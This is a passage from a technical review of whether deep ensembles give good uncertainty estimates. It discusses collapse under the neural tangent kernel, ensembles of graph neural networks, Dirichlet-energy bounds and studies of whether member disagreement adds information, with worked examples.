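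Ashukha and colleagues concluded that exploring different basins is crucial, but some of their own results complicate this. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a single network that averaged its predictions over randomly cropped and flipped versions of each image came close to a deep ensemble of the same size. Separate training runs were not essential either. Snapshot ensembles, which save networks at intervals during one run while the learning rate repeatedly rises and falls, came closest to deep ensembles on small images. Ashukha and colleagues attribute this to the method reaching several basins, whereas Gillis and Trappenberg say that snapshots typically remain in one. The test images in all these experiments resembled the training images, so the results are limited evidence about unfamiliar inputs.

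In later work, Gillis and Trappenberg still call deep ensembles the gold standard and rank them above dropout and SWAG in both calibration and detecting unfamiliar inputs. As further support, they cite improvements from combining SWAG models from several runs. But they also report a 2021 finding by Rahaman and Thiery that the advantage of ensembles shrinks once each member is properly calibrated, and a 2022 finding by Abe and colleagues that much of the benefit is available with fewer computing resources.

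The survey's ratings are qualitative, and those for deep ensembles and dropout rest mainly on benchmarks from 2019 and 2020, so they are not new experimental confirmation. The survey also gives its top rating for detecting unfamiliar inputs to a group of single-network methods that measure how far an input's internal representation lies from those of the training data. These methods have no ensemble members to compare and reach only one basin, which is hard to reconcile with the survey's claim that only several complete networks give the strongest uncertainty estimates.

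## The view that independently trained ensembles collapse too

Separate training runs can produce different functions only if the result of training depends on the random initialization, and in the simplest regression model it does not.

Suppose someone fits a straight line by least squares to eleven points at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The squared error has a single minimum, so training reaches the same slope and intercept from every starting point. A deep ensemble of such lines consists of copies of one line, and its spread is zero at every input, however far from the data. With a noise variance of 1 and a flat prior, the Bayesian variance of the line's height at x is

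1/11 + (x − 0.5)²/1.1

This is about 0.09 in the middle of the data and about 82 at x = 10. Adding members or varying the initial weights more widely would not bring the ensemble closer to these values.

Neural networks have many optima, so the example does not apply to them directly, but it shows that random initialisation alone does not guarantee diverse members. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) makes the same point about networks that model turbulent flow. Random starts and shuffled data can be enough to keep members diverse on some problems, but not in general.

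Young's proof that disagreement can vanish also depends on a single optimum. In a noisy version of the hidden-bit example, the label at X = 1 is 1 with a probability of either 10% or 90%, depending on the hidden bit. Half of the members drawn from an exact posterior would predict 10% and half would predict 90%. But the training loss has a single best prediction of 50%, and every member moves towards it. The average prediction is 50% in both cases, so the trained ensemble loses only the distinction between randomness in the label and uncertainty about the hidden bit.

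A linear model with more weights than data points has many optima, so ensemble members keep part of their random start, as in the earlier two-weight example. In Young's formula for the spread, α² multiplies the squared length of the part of the input perpendicular to all the training inputs. With a Gaussian prior of variance τ² on the weights, the exact posterior variance has τ² in place of α², so the ensemble ranks inputs correctly by uncertainty but its variance is off by a factor of (α/τ)². Ensembles of 256 models, each with 60 weights and 20 training points, matched Young's formula with a median error of 1.9%.

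### What remains of the random start in a very wide network

A very wide neural network behaves much like this second linear model. The linear approximation from the discussion of SWAG, taken at the initial weights θ₀, becomes

f(x; θ) ≈ f₀(x) + g(x)ᵀ(θ − θ₀)

where f₀ is the function the network computes before training and g(x) is again the gradient. The wider the layers, the less each weight has to move to fit the data, and the better the approximation. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, use this linearised regime to work out what a trained ensemble predicts.

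The neural tangent kernel, Θ(x, x′) = g(x)ᵀg(x′), measures how strongly a training step on x′ changes the prediction at x. In an infinitely wide network, it is the same for every random start and stays constant during training. Let X be the training inputs and Y their targets. Gradient descent on squared error, with very small steps, changes the predictions at these rates:

- at the training inputs, −Θ(X, X)(f(X) − Y)
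- at a new input x, −Θ(x, X)(f(X) − Y)

The training errors therefore shrink exponentially to zero. Adding up all the changes at x along the way gives the trained member:

f∞(x) = f₀(x) + Q(x)(Y − f₀(X)), where Q(x) = Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹

Each member is its initial function plus a correction that makes it fit the data. Rearranging separates what members share from what they do not:

f∞(x) = Q(x)Y + [f₀(x) − Q(x)f₀(X)]

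The term Q(x)Y is the same for every member. The initial functions average to zero over random starts, so the bracketed term does too, and the ensemble's average prediction is Q(x)Y. The spread of the members' predictions is the variance of the bracketed term.

The bracket is the error in predicting the random initial function at x from its values at the training inputs. It is zero at those inputs and usually grows away from them, which is why spread can flag unfamiliar inputs. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) uses the same formula to link ensembles to random network distillation, a method that trains one network to imitate a fixed random one and uses the imitation error to measure novelty. At infinite width, that error and the ensemble's variance are equivalent.

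Suppose we multiply the initial function by a factor a, for example by subtracting a frozen copy of (1 − a)f₀ from the network's output. The gradients do not change, so neither does Q. This scaling multiplies the bracket by a and the spread by a², but leaves the average prediction the same.

Suppose there is one training point, with target 3, and Q = 0.5 at a new input. One member initially predicts 1 at the training input and 2 at the new input, and another predicts −1 and −2. After training, they predict 2 + 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 3 and −2 + 0.5 × (3 + 1) = 0 at the new input, with mean 1.5 and variance 2.25. If the initial predictions are scaled by a = 0.1, the trained members predict 1.65 and 1.35, so the mean is still 1.5 but the variance is 0.0225. With a = 0, both predict 1.5, so the ensemble has collapsed completely but its mean is just as accurate as before.

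The bracket does not contain the targets, so recording masses in grams instead of kilograms would make the errors a thousand times larger without changing the spread. The posterior variance of a Gaussian process with a fixed prior does not depend on the targets either, but users normally fit the scale of that prior to the data. Rescaling the targets to a standard range before training removes the dependence on units, but it does not determine the right value of a.

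None of this implies that ordinary wide ensembles have a spread near zero. He and colleagues prove that, with standard initialisation and noise-free targets, the spread lies between the posterior variances of two Gaussian processes. The lower bound comes from the process that describes a wide network in which only the last layer learns, and the upper bound comes from the process whose prior covariance is the neural tangent kernel. The ensemble does not match any Bayesian posterior, because the covariance of its initial functions differs from the kernel that governs training. On a one-dimensional problem with 20 training points in two clusters, this mismatch made an ensemble of networks with 512 units per layer overconfident away from the data. To remedy this, they add a random function to each member.

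### How real networks depart from the formula

The derivation assumes squared-error loss, training to convergence and a constant kernel. He and colleagues acknowledge that this is the "lazy learning" regime, in which the weights hardly move. In practical networks, the gradients change considerably as the network learns useful features, and the formula does not show how much of the initial function remains after such training.

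Finite width adds a second source of disagreement. *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald, 2022) points out that a finite network's kernel depends on its random initialization, so members correct their errors in slightly different ways. Subtracting the whole initial function therefore does not remove all disagreement. The remaining spread is roughly proportional to 1/width, and experiments on small sets of images confirmed this rate for networks of several depths.

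Kobayashi and colleagues also measured how well each source of spread detects unfamiliar inputs, using the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input has a higher spread than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits and tested on pictures of clothing, subtracting the initial function lowered the AUROC from 0.971 to 0.937. For a much larger image classifier, the same subtraction improved detection on most of the unfamiliar datasets. The initial function therefore influences the spread of realistic networks after training, as the formula predicts, but keeping it does not always improve detection. The theory does not strictly apply to the larger classifier, and Kobayashi and colleagues do not claim that it does.

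### Ensembles of ensembles

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, studies collapse by training many networks, dividing them into groups, and treating each group's average prediction as a single member. The disagreement between these members vanishes as the groups grow, although grouping seems at first to make uncertainty estimates more robust.

In regression, this happens because averaging reduces variance. If the predictions of individual networks have variance v at some input, the averages of groups of M networks have variance v/M. With v = 2 and M = 64, the variance between groups is about 0.03. The rest of the disagreement is within the groups, because the total variance of all the networks equals the variance between groups plus the average variance within them. Kirsch derives the corresponding identity for classifiers, with mutual information in place of variance. Mutual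 information here is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions, and it is zero when all members assign the same probabilities.

The toy regression has four training points from a noisy sine curve between −5 and 5. Kirsch trained small networks with one hidden layer of 64 units and formed ten groups, ranging in size from 1 to 64. The uncertainty bands narrowed steadily as the groups grew, even in the gaps between training points, where the data barely constrain the function. Random forests, which average many decision trees, showed the same pattern, so the effect is not specific to neural networks.

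A larger test divided 24 image classifiers into groups, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, mutual information fell on photographs of house numbers, which the classifiers had never seen in training, and the AUROC for recognising these photographs as unfamiliar slowly declined. The collapse may explain only part of that decline. AUROC depends only on how the inputs are ranked, so dividing every spread by the same number would not change it. An estimate from two groups is also much noisier than one from 24, which could lower the AUROC.

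These experiments establish that averages of many networks agree. On their own, they are a reason to look for disagreement between the individual networks, when those are available, rather than between the averages. They would matter far more if a single large network already behaved like an average of many smaller ones, because its user would have no individual members to compare.

### The implicit ensembling hypothesis

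Kirsch proposes that independently trained ensembles collapse too. Each layer of a wide network sums the outputs of many units, which might work like averaging the predictions of many small networks. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles, and its members' predictions would differ less as the networks grew.

The evidence comes from a reproduction of an experiment by Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), using ensembles of ten classifiers trained on handwritten digits. The narrowest networks had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and the widest had 128 times as many. The AUROC in the table measures how well mutual information distinguishes pictures of clothing from digits.

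| Width | Accuracy on digits | Mutual information, digits | Mutual information, clothing | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 98.0% | 0.0397 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
| ×8 | 98.5% | 0.0182 | 0.162 | 0.842 |
| ×32 | 98.7% | 0.0110 | 0.110 | 0.847 |
| ×128 | 98.5% | 0.0096 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

Disagreement fell by three quarters on the digits and by half on the clothing, while accuracy barely changed. A fixed threshold for "too uncertain" would therefore have flagged fewer inputs with the wider networks. But the ratio of disagreement on clothing to disagreement on digits rose from about 6 to about 11, and detection improved slightly. By the definition used here, the estimate moved closer to zero without becoming less informative about which inputs were unfamiliar. Kirsch notes that Fellaji and Pennerath found a significant loss of detection performance in similar networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set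 of small colour photographs, so the outcome depends on the data.

Disagreement on the clothing also levelled off, staying at 0.110 as the width quadrupled between the last two rows. If each network were an average of independent parts whose number grew with width, disagreement should have kept falling.

Kirsch connects the hypothesis to the neural tangent kernel, stating that infinitely wide networks all converge to the same function, so their disagreement vanishes. The formula from He and colleagues contradicts this in general. In the infinite-width limit, every member has the same kernel, but the initial functions are still random, so the spread stays positive. The members become identical only if their initial functions are zero.

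*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) analyses a model in which this condition holds. Each member has D random, fixed features, and training adjusts only the output weights, which start at zero. As D grows, every member approaches the same infinitely wide model. For Gaussian features and N training points, the spread is proportional to 1/(D − N − 1). With six training points, increasing D from 20 to 200 reduces the spread by a factor of about 15. Whether wide ensembles collapse therefore depends on how they are initialised, and the levelling off in the table is consistent with a spread that approaches a positive limit. The experiment is not conclusive, because its networks were classifiers trained with a different loss and with dropout.

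Kirsch also tried to extract the hidden members from one digit classifier of 64 times the base width. An optimiser searched for ten masks that each kept some of the trained weights and removed the rest. Its objective favoured masks that fitted the training data and differed from one another. The ten resulting sub-networks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the full width, and their AUROC was close to that of an ensemble of narrower networks. However, the entropy of their averaged prediction was worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the entropy of the original network's prediction.

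The extraction shows that one wide network contains sub-networks that can disagree, but not that the network's output is an average of them. The search rewarded differences between sub-networks, so it could have created diversity that the original network did not use.

Kirsch also extracted ensembles without a search. Large image classifiers usually average their internal signals over regions of the image before predicting a class. Kirsch removed that averaging and treated the regions as ensemble members. The members disagree partly because they cover different parts of the image. For one family of classifiers, the largest extracted ensembles were better than the original network's entropy at ranking predictions by accuracy, but their calibration was worse. Kirsch describes the results as "mixed but promising".

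Explicit ensembles of ensembles have thus been proved to collapse, and at least two groups have observed that wider networks disagree less. Implicit ensembling remains a conjectured cause. Kirsch says the extraction experiments are consistent with it but do not prove it.

### Ensembles of graph neural networks

*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that ordinary deep ensembles can collapse. A graph is a set of nodes connected by edges, such as places connected by roads or atoms connected by bonds. Each layer of a message-passing graph neural network updates a node's internal description by combining it with those of its neighbours.

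Vieira and colleagues began with PEMS, a dataset of traffic speeds on a road network, where the task is to predict speeds at unlabelled places from speeds measured elsewhere. They trained a single graph network with a mean output and a variance output, and a standard deep ensemble of five networks. For comparison, they fitted a Bayesian graph network by variational inference and a Gaussian process designed for graphs. The simplest baseline made the same prediction at every place, using the mean and variance of the training speeds.

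| Method | NLL | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| Single graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The deep ensemble predicted speeds much more accurately than the constant guess, but its NLL was far worse. The single network's variance output was badly overconfident, and averaging five networks hardly corrected it. On a map, the ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes peaked where the speed was known. The Gaussian process's uncertainty increased with distance from the measurements, as it should. It has an advantage on this task partly because traffic speed varies smoothly along roads and the nodes have no other informative features for a neural network to use.

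The comparison with the Bayesian network counts against the view that independent training makes uncertainty useful. The Bayesian network draws all its members from around one optimum, yet its NLL was 1.07 lower than that of the deep ensemble, which consists of five separately trained networks. This means that it assigned the true speeds a probability density nearly three times as high, as a geometric mean. The two models' root-mean-square errors are almost equal, so the difference in NLL must come mainly from the predicted variances.

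However, this result comes from only one dataset, and the two methods differed in more than the number of optima. Vieira and colleagues halved the Bayesian network's hidden layers to 50 units to speed up training, and multiplied the standard initial scale of its prior by 177.7. The wide prior may have mattered more than the sampling method. We also cannot tell from the total NLL whether the improvement came from a larger spread or from less overconfident variance outputs, and 1.32 is only slightly better than a constant guess. The result refutes the claim that separate training always gives better uncertainty than sampling around one solution, but it does not establish the reverse.

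The other seven datasets covered citation networks, molecules, web pages and other graphs, with both classification and regression tasks. The ensembles beat the constant guess on these datasets, so PEMS was the extreme case, but their advantage over a single network was still small. Vieira and colleagues converted each difference in NLL into a ratio of likelihoods. In published computer vision experiments, ensembles assigned the test data about 20% higher likelihood than a single network did. On graphs, the typical gain was about 5% for regression and about 1% or less for classification. The largest gain among the other regression tasks was about 14%, on Chameleon, a network of web pages in which connected pages often have different target values. Ensembles of ten networks gained no more than ensembles of five.

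### Where the gains came from

An ensemble can lower the NLL by predicting a better mean or a better variance. For regression, Vieira and colleagues separated these effects by keeping the ensemble's mean and replacing its variance. One variant used the variance output of a single randomly chosen member. Another used the average of all five variance outputs and left out the spread among the members' means.

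On two of the three datasets they tested this way, both variants improved on the single network by nearly as much as the full ensemble did. Leaving out the spread therefore made almost no difference, and most of the gain came from the more accurate mean. Chameleon was a partial exception. The best single networks sometimes came close to the full ensemble, so the ensemble mainly protected against an unlucky training run. It could also make coverage worse while improving the NLL, as on Chameleon, where the calibration error rose from 0.137 to 0.266.

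A classifier has no separate mean and variance, so for classification tasks Vieira and colleagues subtracted the ensemble's NLL from the average NLL of its members. The difference is never negative, and it is zero exactly when all members assign the same probability to the correct class. It was close to zero on every classification dataset.

They use the term epistemic collapse for separately trained members converging to nearly the same function, so that the spread between them almost vanishes. In their regression tasks, the epistemic estimate was well below the aleatoric one, whereas they cite an earlier computer vision study by Kendall and Gal in which it was about five times the aleatoric one. The low ratio is weaker evidence of collapse than it looks, because noisy data lower it without any collapse and a variance output also absorbs errors that all the members share.

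The ensembles' behaviour under distribution shift is more informative, because a small spread is harder to justify where errors grow. Vieira and colleagues reassigned the nodes of two datasets so that the networks were trained on nodes in sparsely interconnected neighbourhoods and tested on nodes in densely interconnected ones. On the regression dataset, the ensemble's R², the share of the variation in the targets that it explained, fell from 0.60 to 0.36. Disagreement between the networks should have become more useful there, but the gain in likelihood over one network stayed below 3%. On the classification dataset, accuracy also fell and the gain was below 1%.

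### Different weights, similar functions

Members could agree because training led them all to the same place in weight space. Vieira and colleagues tested this by averaging the members' weights into a single network. If the members had been close together in one simple basin, the averaged network should have performed at least as well as a typical member.

It generally performed worse, and for regression its predictions were about as accurate as a constant guess. In the one case where its NLL improved, it assigned almost the same uncertainty to every input, so it was no more useful. The members therefore had different weights but computed nearly the same function.

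This separates reaching different solutions from gaining different predictions, which people who argue for independent training tend to treat as the same. The test rules out the simplest explanation, that every training run ended at the same weights. It cannot show that the solutions differed in any deeper sense, because averaging the weights of two networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units would also give poor results.

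### A bound on how much members can disagree

Vieira and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the collapse in tasks that predict a value at each node. Message passing mixes information between neighbouring nodes, which tends to make their predictions similar. If all the ensemble members fit the labelled nodes and their predictions vary smoothly from node to node, they can't differ much on the unlabelled nodes in between.

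Their measure of smoothness is the Dirichlet energy, the sum over all edges of the squared difference between the predictions at the two ends:

E(f) = Σ (fᵢ − fⱼ)²

The bound assumes that the average energy of a trained member is at most ρ and that the mean squared error at every labelled node is at most ε². The energy assumption alone would not be enough, because adding a different constant to each member's predictions makes the members disagree everywhere without changing any member's energy. The error assumption prevents this by limiting how far the members' predictions can be from the labels.

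When the members fit the anchors exactly, the argument takes three steps:

1. Write each member's predictions as the ensemble mean plus a deviation. The deviations average to zero, so the members' average energy equals the energy of the mean plus the average energy of the deviations.
2. The mean also fits the anchors, so its energy is at least E_min, the lowest energy of any function that does. The average energy of the deviations is therefore at most ρ − E_min.
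3. Every deviation is zero at the anchors. A function that starts from zero there can become large elsewhere only by changing along edges, which takes energy.

Adding up the spread over all nodes gives

total spread ≤ (ρ − E_min)/λ

where λ depends only on the graph and the position of the anchors. It is small when some nodes have poor connections to any anchor. If the members fit the anchors only approximately, the bound has an extra term that grows with ε².

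If three nodes are in a row and the end nodes are labelled 0 and 2, the smoothest prediction for the middle node is 1, with an energy of 1² + 1² = 2. A member that predicts 1 + d has an energy of 2 + 2d². Here λ = 2, so if the average energy is at most 2.02, the spread at the middle node is at most 0.02/2 = 0.01. With an energy limit of 4, the spread could be as large as 1. If there were nine unlabelled nodes between the ends instead of one, λ would fall to about 0.098, and the same 0.02 of energy above the minimum would allow a total spread of about 0.2, or 0.023 per node on average.

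Vieira and colleagues illustrate the idea on a path of 100 nodes. Ensemble members that were ordinary networks, which did not use the graph, fitted the anchors but disagreed freely from node to node between them. When the members were graph networks, their deviations were smooth, and when they were deeper graph networks, which smooth more, they barely disagreed.

The explanation depends on ρ being small in trained networks, which the theorem assumes but does not prove. An earlier result by Cai and Wang shows that the energy of a graph network's internal descriptions can shrink exponentially with the number of layers, but only if the trained weights are small enough. The smaller collapse on Chameleon fits the explanation, because a network needs more energy to predict different values for connected pages. Vieira and colleagues call this link plausible but do not present it as a consequence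 of the theorem, because members that all learned the same differences between pages would still agree.

A low bound also does not prove that the estimate is bad, because members that agree may all be right if the true values vary smoothly over the graph. Only comparisons such as those on PEMS and under distribution shift can show that the spread was too small.

The theorem applies to any collection of trained networks that meets the two assumptions, however they were trained, so it cannot explain why the Bayesian network did so much better than the deep ensemble on PEMS. Vieira and colleagues suggest that separate runs end near the same function and so disagree far less than the theorem allows, while samples taken around an optimum disagree more, though still within the limit. They did not test this explanation separately. Their experiments also cover only message-passing networks. A graph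 transformer, which can exchange information between nodes that share no edge, may or may not learn to favour smooth predictions. If it does not, the bound does not prevent ensemble members from differing.

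## The view that disagreement is not what makes uncertainty good

An ensemble's total uncertainty combines the uncertainty that each member assigns to its own prediction with the disagreement between members. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) dispute that disagreement is the valuable part, which both views described so far assume. They found that, for image classifiers, disagreement added little information beyond the members' own uncertainty, and that one larger network could match an ensemble. The finding by Vieira and colleagues that ensembles kept most of their gain on two regression datasets without the spread is consistent with this view.

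### What averaging does to squared error

Disagreement has a proven benefit for accuracy, which is easy to mistake for a benefit to uncertainty estimates. For an observed value y and members' predictions μₘ with mean μ̄, the ambiguity identity is

(μ̄ − y)² = (1/M) Σ (μₘ − y)² − (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

The ensemble's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus their spread. This follows from the earlier split of each member's error into a shared part and an individual part. The table applies the identity to three small cases.

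| Predictions | True value | Average member's squared error | Spread | Ensemble's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 6, 8 | 7 | 3.67 | 2.67 | 1 |
| 3, 6, 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 4, 6, 8 | 12 | 38.67 | 2.67 | 36 |

Since the spread is never negative, an ensemble is always at least as accurate as its average member. But it need not be more accurate than its best member. When the true value is 7, the members that predict 6 and 8 each have a squared error of 1, the same as the ensemble.

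Moving the outer predictions from 4 and 8 to 3 and 9 more than doubles the spread, which is the uncertainty estimate. The average member's squared error rises by the same amount as the spread, so the ensemble's accuracy does not change. In the third row, a larger shared error raises the ensemble's squared error to 36 but leaves the spread unchanged. The spread equals the ensemble's squared error only when the average member's squared error is twice the spread, and the identity does not guarantee this. Evidence that diversity improves accuracy therefore does not show that the spread is calibrated.

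### Disagreement after controlling for the members' own uncertainty

A classifier outputs a probability for every class, so even a single member expresses some uncertainty. Abe and colleagues measured it as U = 1 − Σ pᵢ², where pᵢ is the probability of class i. U is zero when one class has all the probability. For an ensemble it splits much as the total variance does in regression:

U of the averaged prediction = average U of the members + disagreement

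Disagreement here is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. Suppose there are two classes, and two members give the first one probabilities of 90% and 50%. Their values of U are 0.18 and 0.5, which average 0.34. The averaged prediction of 70% has a U of 0.42, so disagreement contributes the remaining 0.08.

If disagreement gives an ensemble an extra way to recognise unfamiliar inputs, disagreement should be higher on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones with the same average U across members. To test this, Abe and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks, using ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. They compared the usual test images with shifted ones, which came from separate collections or had artificial blur, fog or noise.

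Without the control, disagreement was higher on the shifted images, as earlier studies had found. Among images with the same average U, disagreement was almost the same on both sets. The difference was usually a few per cent or less, and often not statistically significant. A few combinations of architecture and corruption showed larger increases, but in no consistent pattern. Disagreement rose on the shifted images mainly because the individual members were uncertain about more of them.

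This result is not mathematically inevitable. Two classifiers that are each certain of a different class have an average U of zero and a disagreement of 0.5. Members could therefore have been individually confident while contradicting one another more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, but this seldom happened.

For comparison, Abe and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to 25 noisy points between 0 and 5 and examined its predictions between −5 and 0. Its posterior variance was much higher there than in the training range, even at inputs with the same noise level. Exact Bayesian inference thus produced the difference that the ensembles had not, so they warned against treating ensemble members as true posterior samples.

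Disagreement separated familiar from shifted images in the uncontrolled comparison, so it can be informative by itself. The control shows that it adds little once the members' own uncertainty is known.

### One larger network in place of an ensemble

Abe and colleagues then compared four copies of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, with one wider network of similar accuracy. They used the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, coded as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The ambiguity identity holds for this score too, so disagreement equals the improvement from averaging.

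The ensemble and the wider network had nearly identical Brier scores, about 0.084 on the CIFAR-10 test images and 0.210 on a newer, harder collection of similar images. They also improved on a single ResNet-18 for much the same images, and their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the CIFAR-10 test images and 0.76 on the newer ones. Abe and colleagues concluded that disagreement indicates how much a prediction would improve if the network had more capacity (roughly, more weights).

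Part of this correlation is automatic, because both improvements are measured from the same ResNet-18. If the three models' scores were independent and equally variable, the correlation would still be 0.5. The control comparisons are therefore more persuasive than the correlations. Abe and colleagues repeated the analysis with pairs of single networks and pairs of ensembles of similar accuracy, which also share a baseline. Statistical tests could not distinguish the patterns of improvement in these pairs from the pattern for the ensemble and the wider network.

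The same study examined whether ensembles are unusually robust to distribution shift. Among single networks, performance on familiar images closely predicts performance on shifted ones. Ensembles, mixed-architecture ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout all followed the same trend in accuracy, NLL and Brier score. An ensemble's improvement on shifted images was about what its improvement on familiar ones would predict. On the newer CIFAR-10 images, however, ensembles had some extra robustness by one common measure of calibration.

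Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network, partly because it is not always straightforward to train a single network that matches an ensemble. But they say they found no reason beyond such practical ones to prefer an ensemble to a single network with the same performance.

### Encouraging classifiers to disagree

Comparing already trained models cannot show what would happen if the members disagreed more, so Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) varied disagreement directly in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*. They trained 574 ensembles of image classifiers, most with four members, and added a term to the loss that rewarded or penalised disagreement to varying degrees. The table shows how accuracy changed relative to ordinary training.

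| | Small networks | Large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding disagreement | Better in 73% of 86 ensembles | Worse in 61% of 134 ensembles, no significant change in 29% |
| Penalising disagreement | Worse in 56% of 82 ensembles, unchanged in 40% | Similar or better in 74% of 149 ensembles |

On ImageNet, an ordinary ensemble of three networks was 71.49% accurate. A moderate reward for disagreement reduced accuracy to 71.10% and a strong one to 70.16%, while a mild penalty for disagreement reduced it to 71.37%. NLL, Brier score and calibration error followed similar trends on the smaller datasets, so rewarding disagreement between large classifiers also made their predicted probabilities worse.

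The explanation is that the members of a confident, correct ensemble have little room to disagree. Suppose that four members all give the correct class a probability of 99%. Even if three rise to 100%, the fourth can fall only to 96% without lowering the average. If one member falls to 50% while the others stay at 99%, the average falls to about 87% and the NLL rises from 0.010 to 0.142.

This would matter little if training could make members disagree only on the test predictions they get wrong, but those aren't known in advance. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble correctly classified most of the test images on which the reward produced strong disagreement. Large networks are confident and correct on most images, so added disagreement can harm their predictions most. Small networks make more hesitant or mistaken predictions, which averaging over different members can improve.

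Regression has no such ceiling. If four members all predict the true value of 5, one can move to 4 and another to 6 without changing the mean. Abe and colleagues therefore predicted that the harm they found from encouraging disagreement in large classifiers would not occur in regression ensembles of any size. Their experiments confirmed that large regression ensembles can benefit when training encourages disagreement.

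They also examined whether diversity helps when it doesn't reduce the members' accuracy, by combining networks with different architectures but similar performance. These mixed ensembles were generally slightly better than ensembles of one architecture whose members were equally good. Choosing stronger members improved the ensembles far more, even though stronger networks made more similar predictions, so selecting a classifier ensemble by its diversity would often mean rejecting the best one.

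### Spread as the effect of added capacity

Dern and colleagues proved a version of the single-network claim for regression. Their members are the random-feature models from the discussion of collapse, in which training adjusts only the output weights. The proof rests on these assumptions:

- Each member has more features than there are training points (D > N), so it can fit the data exactly.
- All members use the same training data and differ only in their random features.
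- The output weights start at zero, and training applies no penalty on their size. Each member therefore finds the smallest weights that fit the data.
- The features rarely take extreme values, and they are almost never redundant on the training data. ReLU features violate the second condition, but smooth functions arbitrarily close to them satisfy it.

The features need not follow a Gaussian distribution, which many earlier analyses assumed. As the number of features grows, a single model approaches a fixed function:

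h∞(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y

The matrix K contains the average products of the features at each pair of training inputs, k(x) contains these averages for x paired with each training input, and y lists the targets. Dern and colleagues write the average prediction of a finite member as h∞(x) plus a correction, and prove that the correction is zero. An infinitely large ensemble of finite models therefore makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model.

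This result gives the spread of a large ensemble a precise meaning. The spread is the average squared distance between a member h and the members' mean, and the mean is now h∞:

spread at x = E[(h(x) − h∞(x))²]

The spread measures how far a member's prediction would move if the member had unlimited capacity. Suppose half the members predict 2 at some input and half predict 4. The infinitely wide model predicts 3, and the spread is 1, whatever the true value is.

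The equivalence also holds approximately for finite models. For Gaussian features and six training points, the average of five members with 200 features each has a variance proportional to 1/(5 × 193) = 1/965. A single model with all 1,000 features has a variance proportional to 1/993, so the two should be almost equally accurate. Dern and colleagues found that ensembles and single neural networks with the same total number of parameters also had similar errors when predicting California house prices. They also proved that, with a small penalty on the weights, the two limiting predictions differ by at most an amount proportional to the penalty.

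Whether the spread also measures epistemic uncertainty depends on the features. With Gaussian features, the spread equals the posterior variance of a Gaussian process multiplied by a factor that is the same at every input, so the two rank inputs in the same order. This relation does not hold in general. In an example with six training points and 200 ReLU features, the spread differed substantially from the Gaussian process variance across the inputs. Dern and colleagues conclude that without this relation, the spread has no standard Bayesian or frequentist interpretation as uncertainty.

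Their interpretation of spread as the effect of capacity depends on the weights starting at zero. Ordinary networks start from random functions, and under the formula from He and colleagues they still have some spread at infinite width. Adding capacity cannot remove that part, so the theorem explains at most some of the spread in ordinary networks.

### Spread as the effect of training randomness

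*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* interprets the same quantity more favourably. It takes a frequentist approach, considering how much a prediction would vary if one repeated the data collection and the training. It simulates new data with the bootstrap, here by giving the training examples random weights, and trains several networks with different random seeds on each reweighted dataset. The total disagreement then splits into a part due to the data and a part due to the seeds. A deep ensemble, which uses one dataset and many seeds, should capture the second part.

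In experiments on skin images, news articles and two sets of everyday photographs, the part of epistemic uncertainty due to the data was 0.21 to 0.55 times as large as the part due to the seeds. The disagreement in an ordinary deep ensemble was 0.83 to 0.94 times as large as the seed part, and the two ranked the test inputs similarly, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.96. The paper concludes that ensembles work because they capture the larger part of epistemic uncertainty.

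That conclusion also requires the total to measure epistemic uncertainty correctly. The paper proves that, as the dataset grows, the bootstrap estimate approaches the Bayesian mutual information between the label and the model's parameters. The proof assumes that the model family contains the truth and that the data determine the parameters uniquely, and the paper acknowledges that these assumptions are doubtful for deep networks. Moreover, if the best parameters are unique and training finds them, the random seed makes no difference and the members of a deep ensemble all agree. The proof therefore covers a case where the seed contributes nothing to the total, whereas in the experiments it accounts for most of it.

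The measurements are compatible with the theorem by Dern and colleagues, whose random features are one form of training randomness. Both accounts treat spread as a measure of how much the result depends on arbitrary training choices. They differ on whether this dependence should be called epistemic uncertainty, and neither proves that it increases where an ordinary network makes larger errors.

### Whether more diverse methods rank higher

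*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) compared fourteen methods on several tasks and found that their ranking depends heavily on the task. If disagreement between separately trained networks were the main source of good epistemic estimates, deep ensembles should consistently rank above methods that sample around one network.

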